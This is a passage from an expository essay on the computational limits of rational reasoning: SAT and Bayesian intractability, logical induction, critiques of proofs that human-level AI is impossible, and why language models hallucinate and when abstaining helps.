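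In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to answer an old question about whole numbers. They showed that if each number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, there must be three numbers of the same colour with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits, but the computation took only about two days on 800 processor cores.

These successes are consistent with the hardness of satisfiability, which is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, every method that always gives the right answer must be slow on some problems, but those may be rare or of no interest. Small problems can also be difficult. For example, twelve pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only eleven holes. Encoding this for a SAT solver takes 132 statements of the form "pigeon 3 is in hole 7", fewer than Cherniak's 138. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the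 kind of reasoning behind most of these solvers, needs exponentially many steps as the number of pigeons grows. A program that can count avoids this problem but will have other difficult cases.

Hard cases are not always rare. Encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case, such as factoring the product of two huge primes. A generally capable machine could handle most everyday consistency checks and still be unable to work out what its evidence implies about an encrypted message.

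### Revising beliefs on evidence

A coherent agent also has to revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something. To do this with 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient, a doctor could list the probability of every combination, but there are about a billion combinations. A Bayesian network stores the same information more compactly. It gives the probability of each fact for each possible state of its direct causes, so it needs at most 240 numbers (30 × 2³) if no fact has more than three direct causes.

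Such a network stores probabilities compactly, but calculating exact probabilities from it is NP-hard, as Gregory Cooper proved in 1990. For example, a network could use a coin toss to decide whether each of Cherniak's 138 statements is true, and have a final fact that is true if the resulting combination satisfies all the person's beliefs. The probability of the final fact is the number of combinations that work, divided by 2¹³⁸. It is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, so calculating it would also solve satisfiability. Cooper's theorem applies to methods that have to work on networks of any shape. Exact calculation is fast in networks with at most one path between any two facts.

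An approximate answer would be good enough for most purposes, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation can be NP-hard too. Suppose we add an alarm to the network. It always goes off if the coin tosses satisfy the beliefs, and otherwise goes off with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Now suppose we hear it. If the beliefs are inconsistent, it must be a false alarm. If even one combination of tosses satisfies them, a real alarm is at least 2⁶² times as likely as a false one. The probability that the tosses satisfy the beliefs, given the alarm, is therefore either zero or very close to one, so we could tell whether the beliefs are consistent even from an estimate that was off by 0.4.

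A program that always answers "50 per cent" is never off by more than 50 percentage points. Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that guaranteeing a smaller error for every network and every piece of evidence is NP-hard. But the theorem covers networks with probabilities extremely close to zero, like that of the false alarm. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast approximation method for networks without such extreme probabilities.

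Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij applied these results to psychology in 2011. Some psychologists model people as Bayesian reasoners, and answer the objection that Bayesian calculation is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it. The three replied that the approximation is often intractable too, unless the theorist also restricts the problems the brain has to solve. The same reply applies to a designer who promises that a machine will be "approximately Bayesian" about everything. The designer has to say which problems the machine will be good at, or accept that it will be slow or badly wrong on some of them.

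### The cost of breadth

The computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman found in the 1980s that keeping a machine to the easy problems often means limiting what it can express. An ordinary database can record that Jack is married and George isn't, and look up either fact almost instantly. But it can't record that either Anne or George is married without specifying which.

A puzzle by Levesque shows why incomplete information makes reasoning slower. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If Anne is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is yes in both cases. Stanovich reports that more than 80 per cent of people say there is no way to tell. This puzzle has only two cases to check, but a problem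 with 100 such unknowns could have 2¹⁰⁰.

In 1984 Brachman and Levesque showed that one small addition can make a language intractable. They studied a simple language for describing categories, such as "a person whose children are all doctors", and the task of determining whether one category always includes another. In the basic language, the time this takes grows with at most the square of the length of the descriptions. They then added a construction that can narrow "child" to "child who is male", which allows descriptions such as "a person whose sons are all doctors". This addition made the task as hard as satisfiability.

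A restricted language can still be useful. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 300,000 concepts, mostly does without "or" and "not", and an ordinary computer can sort all its categories in seconds. But Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that if people can't express what they need in a restricted language, they will have to put it somewhere the fast reasoning can't use it. A machine with human-level ability would need to understand "or", "not" and "some", because people use them all the time. It therefore couldn't use a restricted language to avoid hard problems, although it could give up on a question that was taking too long.

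Board games offer another way to keep a problem small. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers (the 8 × 8 version of draughts), which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Dozens of computers had worked on it, almost continuously, since 1989. The team proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and produced a program that never loses. The proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every 5 million positions, because they could ignore positions that good play never reaches.

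Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions. If solving the game took one calculation for every 5 million positions, a machine doing a billion calculations a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years.

Even in checkers, the proof doesn't provide everything that ideal rationality requires. Suppose several moves preserve the draw, but the player would rather win. The move with the highest expected utility is the one after which this opponent is most likely to make a mistake. Which move that is depends on the opponent, so the player can't find it by analyzing the board alone.

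### A remote digit of π

Expected utility theory also assumes that a rational agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, and it bothered Savage in the case of the gambler who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the assumption rules out uncertainty about any mathematical statement.

To see why, suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so there is no possible situation in which 1 + 1 = 2 but the digit is something else. An agent that obeys the laws of probability is never less sure of a statement than of something that implies it, so it has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. More generally, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein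 and colleagues, 2016) points out that a coherent reasoner has to give a probability of 100 per cent to the output of any computation that finishes, however long it takes.

Somebody who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10 per cent. This is irrational by the standard test, because anyone who has calculated it can make him lose money for certain. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if the digit is 7. If the digit is 7, they can buy the ticket from him for 10 cents and collect €1. If it isn't, they can sell him the ticket for 10 cents and pay him nothing.

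I. J. Good suggested treating the gambler as playing a guessing game against an accomplice, who knows the digit and reveals only part of what he knows. The gambler can then be coherent while being unsure what the accomplice knows. But the gambler wanted to bet on π, so this addresses a different problem. Others keep perfect coherence as the standard and measure how far somebody falls short of it. We can then say that one person is less incoherent than another, but the sensible 10 per cent still counts as a failure.

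### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a standard that a computer can meet. It describes a reasoner who publishes a probability for every mathematical statement each day, while a slow, reliable process adds to a list of proven theorems. The probabilities serve as prices. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

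Traders try to make money from the reasoner's mistakes. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most she ever had at risk was the $4.50 she had spent by day 9. From day 10 on, every share she holds is worth $1, so she is $5 ahead and gains another 50 cents each day for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the reasoner when her possible losses have a limit and her possible gains don't. More exactly, she exploits it if the set

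$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper one. $T_i$ is her trade on day $i$, including what she paid or received, and $D_n$ is the list of theorems proven by day $n$. $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ contains every way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with those theorems and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". $W(\ldots)$ is what all her trades so far would be worth if the labelling $W$ were correct.

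A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. The trader may think for longer each day, but her thinking time can grow only polynomially with the number of days. This restriction separates the standard from the old one. A bookmaker who happens to know the 87,653rd digit of π can profit from the reasoner once, but the reasoner fails the standard only if someone has a practical method for profiting from it repeatedly.

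She can also make money from two statements that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose someone has proved that at least one of them is true. If one costs 20 cents and the other 30, she can buy ten shares of each for $5 and know that together they are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays out only when a proof appears. Prices there would be estimates of whether a statement is provable, and wouldn't have to obey basic laws of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100 per cent.

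Many good properties follow from being unexploitable. If the reasoner's probability for some statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 per cent, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, so the probability must eventually converge. The final probabilities are coherent, because a trader could also make unlimited profit from any lasting mismatch between them. A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. After enough examples, the reasoner will become confident that the next output will be 0, 1 or 2, even if the program won't finish running for centuries. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the reasoner will learn to give a probability of about 10 per cent that a digit it hasn't had time to calculate is a 7. That probability will eventually move to 0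 or 100 per cent, once the reasoner has a proof of what the digit is.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard. It lists all the polynomial-time traders and each day adds another to a kind of investment fund, with a strict budget for each trader and less weight for those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the whole fund cannot make more than a tiny profit. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would make money at any price. The rules therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so that between a price at which they buy and one at which they sell, there is a price at which they do neither.

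This goes some way towards the theory that Savage doubted was possible, but it leaves out the cost of thinking. The algorithm doesn't choose which statements to think about, and the paper calls it impractical. Of the 17 desirable properties the paper collects from earlier work, the algorithm has the first 12. It isn't efficient, and it can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. It also can't always become certain of a general law as more and more of the law's instances are confirmed. No computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit can do that.

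A logical inductor is guaranteed to do very little at any particular time. Someone could replace its beliefs for the first million days with random numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor, because what happens in a finite number of days can't give a trader unlimited gains. Nor can any program calculate how long to wait before the reasoner will be 99 per cent sure of a given theorem. If one could, we would have a mechanical test for whether any statement is provable. We would check the statement's probability at the deadline for 99 per cent, then at the deadlines for 99.9 per cent, 99.99 per cent and so on, while also searching for a proof. If the statement were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it weren't, it would eventually miss a deadline, because its probability would never approach 100 per cent. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no such test exists. So we know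 that a machine could eventually become coherent about mathematics, but this gives us no reason to expect it to be coherent at any particular time.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The results so far concern ideal reasoning, which people don't achieve either. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims that even building a machine with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. Its argument concerns machines that learn from examples of human behaviour.

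They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she wants from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each consisting of a situation $s$ and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

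$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

$B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those a person might show in situation $s$, and $n$ is the length of the situation's description. If two of ten possible behaviours would be human-like, a random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time, and she has to beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as $n$ grows, but only polynomially. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

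The proof compares this with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get examples labelled yes or no, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could solve it by running her method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, we would know that the labels were predictable. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that she can't have such a method, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks human-like.

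Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that $\mathcal{D}$ means two things in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore establishes that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but not that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn.

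Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would apply to the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for these photographs" changes nothing in the mathematics, yet computers learned to label them years ago. The reasoning would even "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Learning works in these cases because the data have structure and the learning method has suitable inductive biases. Similarly, satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when every condition involves at most two statements, as in the chain of 138 above.

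Van Rooij and colleagues stress that human thinking is general and can deal with an unlimited range of situations, which might offer a way to repair the proof. Someone with pen and paper can follow almost any procedure, including one that encrypts messages with a secret key. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted messages from examples, so some human behaviour is too hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that such cases are unnatural if the learner never sees the key or the intermediate steps, and that learning may become easier if it does. He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, because their working memory is so limited. To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to prove things about it, which nobody has done.

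Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. He notes that he hasn't proved the opposite, so human behaviour may still be too hard to learn. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in a 2026 article on combining psychology with AI, without supplying the step missing from the proof.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be more about how human-like a machine is than about how able it is. Dr Ingenia's program passes by doing what people would do, so if everybody gets a sum wrong, the program fails by giving the correct answer. A machine could match or exceed people at every task they can do and still not predict their mistakes. The theorem would therefore imply that copying human irrationality is hard, but it would leave open whether a machine could have human-level ability without that irrationality.

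### What hardness rules out

If P ≠ NP, no machine that can represent the full range of problems people can state will always find the best answer in a reasonable time. This limit would rule out perfect rationality as economists define it. It applies however the machine is built, whether a designer writes the program or the machine learns from data.

Coherence alone, however, can take very little computation. A machine could toss a coin for each of Cherniak's 138 statements to decide whether to be certain that it was true or certain that it was false. It could then work out almost instantly whether any combination of them was true according to its beliefs. All its probabilities would be 0 or 100 per cent and would obey every law of probability, so a bookmaker who knew only logic could not find a set of bets on which it was sure to lose. But the machine would be useless, because it would be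 certain of things like rain for no reason and couldn't change its mind when it saw evidence against them. Staying coherent while learning from evidence about a complicated world takes far more computation.

None of this makes the familiar human errors unavoidable. The comparison that prevents the Linda error takes little computation even for a long list of beliefs, since 138 statements form only 9,453 pairs. Checking pairs wouldn't catch every inconsistency, because three beliefs can conflict even when each pair is consistent, as in the example of Ann and Ben. So a broadly able machine is likely to have some inconsistencies that take a great deal of reasoning to find, but the hardness results give no reason to expect it to judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

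## Must a general reasoner sometimes err or decline to answer?

NP-hardness limits what a machine can do in a reasonable time, but some problems can't be solved by any machine, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing discussed such problems in a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. This leads to the objection that machines can't be intelligent, because a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually decide about any formula.

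Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. He suggested that we could let a machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, since mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques and we usually give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but added that the theorems don't limit how much intelligence a machine may show if it doesn't claim to be infallible.

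A machine that gives no answer for the hard formulas never gives a false one, so it is infallible in the sense used here. The theorems rule out only a machine that is never wrong and always answers. They do not address whether a machine that often declines to answer could match a competent person.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which an electrical or mechanical fault makes a machine do something its designer didn't intend, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine outputs a false statement. A machine with no faults can still make errors of conclusion. It could, for example, print "0 = 1" repeatedly. More realistically, it might generalise from experience, as English children do when they decide that everybody speaks English, and any such method will sometimes lead to false conclusions.

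### The halting problem

A program could test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop. A general method for telling whether programs stop would settle this and many other open problems in mathematics. Finding such a method is called the halting problem, and Turing's 1936 work implies that none exists.

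To see why, suppose a program H is meant to read any program and answer "stops" or "runs for ever". We write a program D that contains a copy of H, applies it to D's own text, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops. If H never answers, D waits for ever. H is therefore either wrong or silent about D. We can add the correct answer about D to H as a special case, but this gives us a new program, and the same construction produces a new D about which that program is wrong or silent.

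A machine can still avoid wrong answers. It can run the program it is asked about for an hour, answer "stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It could also recognise some endless loops. The theorem implies only that it can't give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program.

Real computers have finite memory, so a program running on one must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. A larger computer could in principle detect this repetition. But Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so detecting it could take too long to be practical.

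### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

No program can solve the halting problem. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, claim that a human-like machine must also fail on problems that a more specialised program always gets right. They attribute this to requiring the machine to answer correctly however a problem is worded, which they call consistent reasoning and regard as central to human intelligence.

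In their main example, a patient called Jen receives two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver $a_1$ and $a_2$ units of a drug per second. She needs one unit in total, in the shortest possible time. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the durations in seconds, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise } x_1 + x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1, \quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

With $a_1 = 1/10$ and $a_2 = 1/2$, she should have 2 seconds of the second treatment and none of the first.

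The difficulty arises when a program describes the numbers. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a question specify a number by a program that, for any $n$, returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of the number. Many different programs describe the same number.

Suppose the first rate is exactly ½, and the second is either ½ or differs from it by $2^{-k}$ for some whole number $k$. If the rates differ even slightly, Jen should have only the faster treatment. If they are equal, any way of dividing the 2 seconds is correct. A machine can request more and more precise values from the program, and if the rates differ, it will eventually detect which is larger. But if they are equal, it will keep getting ½, and these replies will never show whether a difference would appear at greater precision.

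Part I of the paradox is that a program can avoid all errors if it meets only one description of each problem. In this example, only one description is of a tie, so the designer can store it with a correct answer. For the others, the program requests more precise input until it detects a difference. Given another description of the tie, it may run forever, but it won't give a wrong answer.

According to Part II, a machine that always answers, whatever the description, will be wrong infinitely often. In a simplified version of the construction, we write a program for the second rate that simulates the machine answering this very question, and returns ½ until the machine has answered. Suppose the machine answers after $k$ steps. If it gives Jen at least as much of the first treatment as of the second, our program sets the rate to ½ + $2^{-k}$, so she should have had only the second. Otherwise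 the program sets the rate to ½ − $2^{-k}$, so she should have had only the first. The earlier replies of ½ were all within the permitted error, so the program is a legitimate description of the rate, and the machine's answer is wrong.

More speed or memory doesn't help. The question contains the machine's own code, which is why Bastounis and colleagues can limit its length. For any $N$, they can write $N$ questions that the machine gets wrong, each with

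$$\text{length} \le \text{length}(\text{AI}) + \epsilon + \log N,$$

where $\epsilon$ is at most 3,300 characters in the programming language MATLAB. For a trillion questions, $\log N$ is 12. They need only the part of the code that handles arithmetic. If that takes up a million characters, each question has at most 1,003,312, about as many as two novels.

Part III concerns checking the machine's answers. Suppose the machine recommends the second treatment, and a checker is told that the first is a correct answer. The machine is right if the rates are equal and wrong if the first is faster by some tiny amount, so having one correct answer isn't enough to check another. A checker that tosses coins can't give the right verdict more than half the time on every question. If it could, another program could go through the possible sequences of tosses, adding up the probability of each verdict until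 one passed 50 per cent. That verdict would always be right, so the program would be a perfect checker without randomness, which is impossible.

According to Part IV, a machine may give a correct answer that nobody can prove. We can show this by replacing the machine in the construction with a search through all the proofs in standard mathematics. If the search finds a proof that some treatment plan is correct, the program changes the second rate to make that plan wrong. As long as standard mathematics proves only truths, the search never succeeds. The rates are therefore equal and every plan is correct, but none can be proved correct in standard mathematics.

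Part V proposes a machine that takes a time limit along with the question and returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it will solve every problem that has a single solution, but it will always answer "I don't know" when there is a tie. The time limit is necessary because no program can work out for every description whether more time would help.

### What the paradox requires

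Bastounis and colleagues describe these problems as basic arithmetic, but their construction depends on programs that describe numbers, and people seldom see a dosage written as a million characters of code. If the two rates are written as ordinary fractions, a machine can compare them exactly and never be wrong.

The errors can also be harmless. If the second rate is ½ + 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the machine prescribes 2 seconds of the first treatment, it has chosen the wrong treatment, but this lengthens Jen's treatment by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ seconds. A satisficer or a doctor would accept the plan. It still counts as an error because the theorem measures the distance between the machine's plan and a correct one, rather than how much worse off the plan leaves the patient.

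A designer might try to avoid both errors and refusals by limiting the length of questions. For any fixed limit, there are only finitely many questions, so a table of correct answers exists, although it would be enormous and nobody knows how to compute it. The paper's reply is that a human-level machine can't set a limit, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. This argument is weak, because a person can find the last digit by scrolling straight to the end but can't understand an arbitrarily long program that way.

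People aren't consistent reasoners in this sense either. In the Linda experiments, the share of students who made the error depended on the wording. If the groups were alike, some students would have been right on one version and wrong on the other. A machine required to reason consistently about every description would therefore have to do more than match a competent person.

The claim that such a machine "cannot be 'almost sure'" also needs qualifying. Part III rules out a checker that is more than 50 per cent reliable on every possible question, including questions built to defeat the machine. A doctor who says she is 95 per cent sure of her diagnoses means that about 95 in 100 will turn out right. The theorem does not prevent a machine from being right that often, or even 99.99 per cent of the time, on the questions people actually ask.

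### A program that defeats an accurate machine

A machine that may decline to answer escapes Part II. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that it still can't match people. They define three properties:

- Accuracy: the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- Trust: a certain group of people assume that the system is accurate.
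- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three. One of their proofs is about deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be the system. The troublesome program, which they name after the logician Kurt Gödel, is

```
1  if A(this program) = "well-behaved" then
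2      loop for ever
3  else
4      stop
```

Line 1 runs A on the program's own text. If A returns "well-behaved", line 2 makes the program loop forever, so A is wrong. If A returns "not well-behaved", the program goes to line 4 and stops, so A is also wrong. An accurate A must therefore return "don't know", which also sends the program to line 4. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, although A can't return "well-behaved".

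This version requires that A always finish its calculations and use no randomness. The full Gödel program takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's calculations about P. It first checks that A could really take the steps in the record. If the record ends with the verdict "well-behaved" and P accepts inputs of this kind, it runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, any P that it runs must finish, so the Gödel program always finishes too. But if A could classify the Gödel program as well-behaved, we could give the program its own text and the record that ends in that verdict. Its output would then have to equal the same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

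The argument also works with finite time limits. For any deadline of $T$ steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably doesn't stop in time, but an accurate system that runs for slightly less than $T$ steps must answer "don't know" when asked whether the program stops by the deadline. A system that runs for longer than $T$ steps can answer correctly, because the program will still be waiting for the system's answer when the deadline passes.

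They also weaken the requirement from accuracy to calibration. If the system answers "halts" with probability $p$ above zero, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 25 percentage points of $p$. Their program runs the system many times on the program itself to test whether $p$ is above one half. It loops for ever if the test finds that $p$ is above one half, and halts if the test finds that it is not. The program halts at most 1 per cent of the time if $p$ is 70 per cent, and at least 99 per cent of the time if $p$ is 30 per cent. If $p$ is exactly 50 per cent, the test rarely reaches a conclusion, so the program halts at most 10 per cent of the time. The system is badly calibrated in each case, so it must never answer "halts" for this program, even though the program then halts at least 99 per cent of the time.

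Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always answer "don't know", though their definition would still let it answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. They also apply calibration to each program separately. We usually call a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days he gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. A system could be calibrated in this sense over thousands of programs and still be badly wrong about this program.

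### Does the same trick work on people?

Suppose a program asks a mathematician named Dana to type whether it will stop. If she types "yes", it loops forever. If she types anything else, or nothing for an hour, it stops. Dana never makes false claims, so she can't type "yes". A colleague who trusts her can work out that the program will stop. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Dana isn't a human-level reasoner, because another person can prove the answer to a question that she can't answer correctly.

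Dana can still whisper to her colleague that the program will stop, because the program reacts only to what she types. The machine can't do this in the construction, because the program reacts to its only answer. But if we let the machine give a second answer that the program doesn't receive, the machine could also say that the program will stop.

The colleague's advantage comes entirely from assuming that Dana is accurate. A second machine that made the same assumption about A could also solve A's Gödel program, so the result doesn't show a difference between people and machines. A can't use the assumption to solve its own program. If A assumed it was accurate, concluded that the program would stop and gave that answer, the program would loop forever and A would be inaccurate.

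The assumption is also risky because Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to be based on tests, which may have missed a fault. The person's conclusion is then no more certain than the tests, even though the machine has to be right every time.

Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone them all, since another might be cleverer. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that human reasoning is limited and error-prone, and don't claim it is superior overall. They acknowledge that a system could fail on their problem and still solve a vast number of interesting ones. One failure of this kind wouldn't stop a machine from matching competent people across the broad range of tasks they can do.

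Both papers derive failures from a machine's own code, and Bastounis and colleagues note that the failures will differ between machines. A machine could get all of these questions wrong, or decline to answer them, without being influenced by stereotypes, wording or irrelevant numbers. The "human-like fallibility" that Bastounis and colleagues describe means only that the machine is sometimes wrong, as people are.

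### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models also make false statements, known as hallucinations, about ordinary matters. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) traces some of these to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which the model can't work out from anything else it has seen.

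Suppose the training text contains a million such facts, and half of them appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of facts seen once to estimate the chance that the next fact will be new. A model that predicts well should therefore give new lunches about half of its probability. But it can't tell which new lunches really happened, and there are vastly more false possibilities than true ones. If we let it write freely about lunches, about half of its statements will be false. In the simplest version of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99 per cent over possible training sets,

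$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen exactly once, and $n$ is the number of facts in the training data. When $n$ is one million, the last term is 0.007. The theorem also assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the strength of these relationships varied greatly between models and data sets, so the formula is more useful for identifying what affects hallucination than for predicting its exact rate.

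The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to other errors by comparing writing a valid statement with recognising one. If a test is half valid statements and half random errors, and sorting them by the model's probabilities misclassifies 10 per cent, then under the paper's conditions about 20 per cent or more of what the model writes will be wrong. Such errors can come from a poor model as well as from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out its reasoning, reliably got such counts right.

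A model with coherent beliefs can still make a false statement of this kind. If it assigns a probability of 1/365 to each possible date of a stranger's birthday, it has made no mistake in reasoning. But if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

Later stages of training don't teach models to admit that they don't know, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A student would guess on such a test too, so a model's guess may be a rational response to bad scoring rather than a flaw in reasoning.

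Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 75 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent.

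### Declining to answer

Suppose a machine faces 1,000 questions. It has a 99 per cent chance of being right on 600 of them, 70 per cent on 300 and 20 per cent on the other 100. If it answers them all, it can expect 824 correct answers and 176 wrong ones. If it answers only when it is at least 90 per cent sure, it can expect 594 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and it leaves 400 unanswered. On a test that gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, declining lowers its expected score from 824 to 594. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, declining raises its expected score from −760 to 540.

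The machine needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, because if it overestimates, it will answer questions it should have declined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But Kalai and Vempala point out that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after further training meant to make it more useful and less prone to false statements.

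A threshold of 90 per cent reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. To be infallible, a machine has to answer only when it can't be wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It shows that false statements aren't inevitable, but it can answer only sums and the questions on its list.

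Abstaining also works better for statements than for decisions. A doctor can decline to say which disease a patient has, but she still has to treat the patient or leave him untreated, and either could turn out badly. A machine making this decision can report that one treatment has a 70 per cent chance of being right, but if it chooses treatments on those odds, it will sometimes choose the wrong one, however cautious its statements are.

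### Guessing first and checking afterwards

A machine can avoid errors while declining fewer questions if one part guesses answers and another part checks them. The Logic Theorist worked this way. Today the guesses can come from a language model, and a proof checker such as Lean can test every step of a formal proof against fixed rules.

The guesser can be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a valid proof, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, so the machine either presents a correct proof or reports that it hasn't found one. But if the checker accepted 1 in 10,000 invalid proofs, a machine that made 300 attempts to prove a false statement would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting one accepted. A machine that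 makes more guesses therefore needs a more reliable checker.

Suppose a company has 700 mathematical papers that a language model wrote, and Lean has checked the proofs in 400 of them. The other 300 could contain errors that nobody has noticed. Publishing only the 400 would make errors much less likely, but would hold back results that may well be correct.

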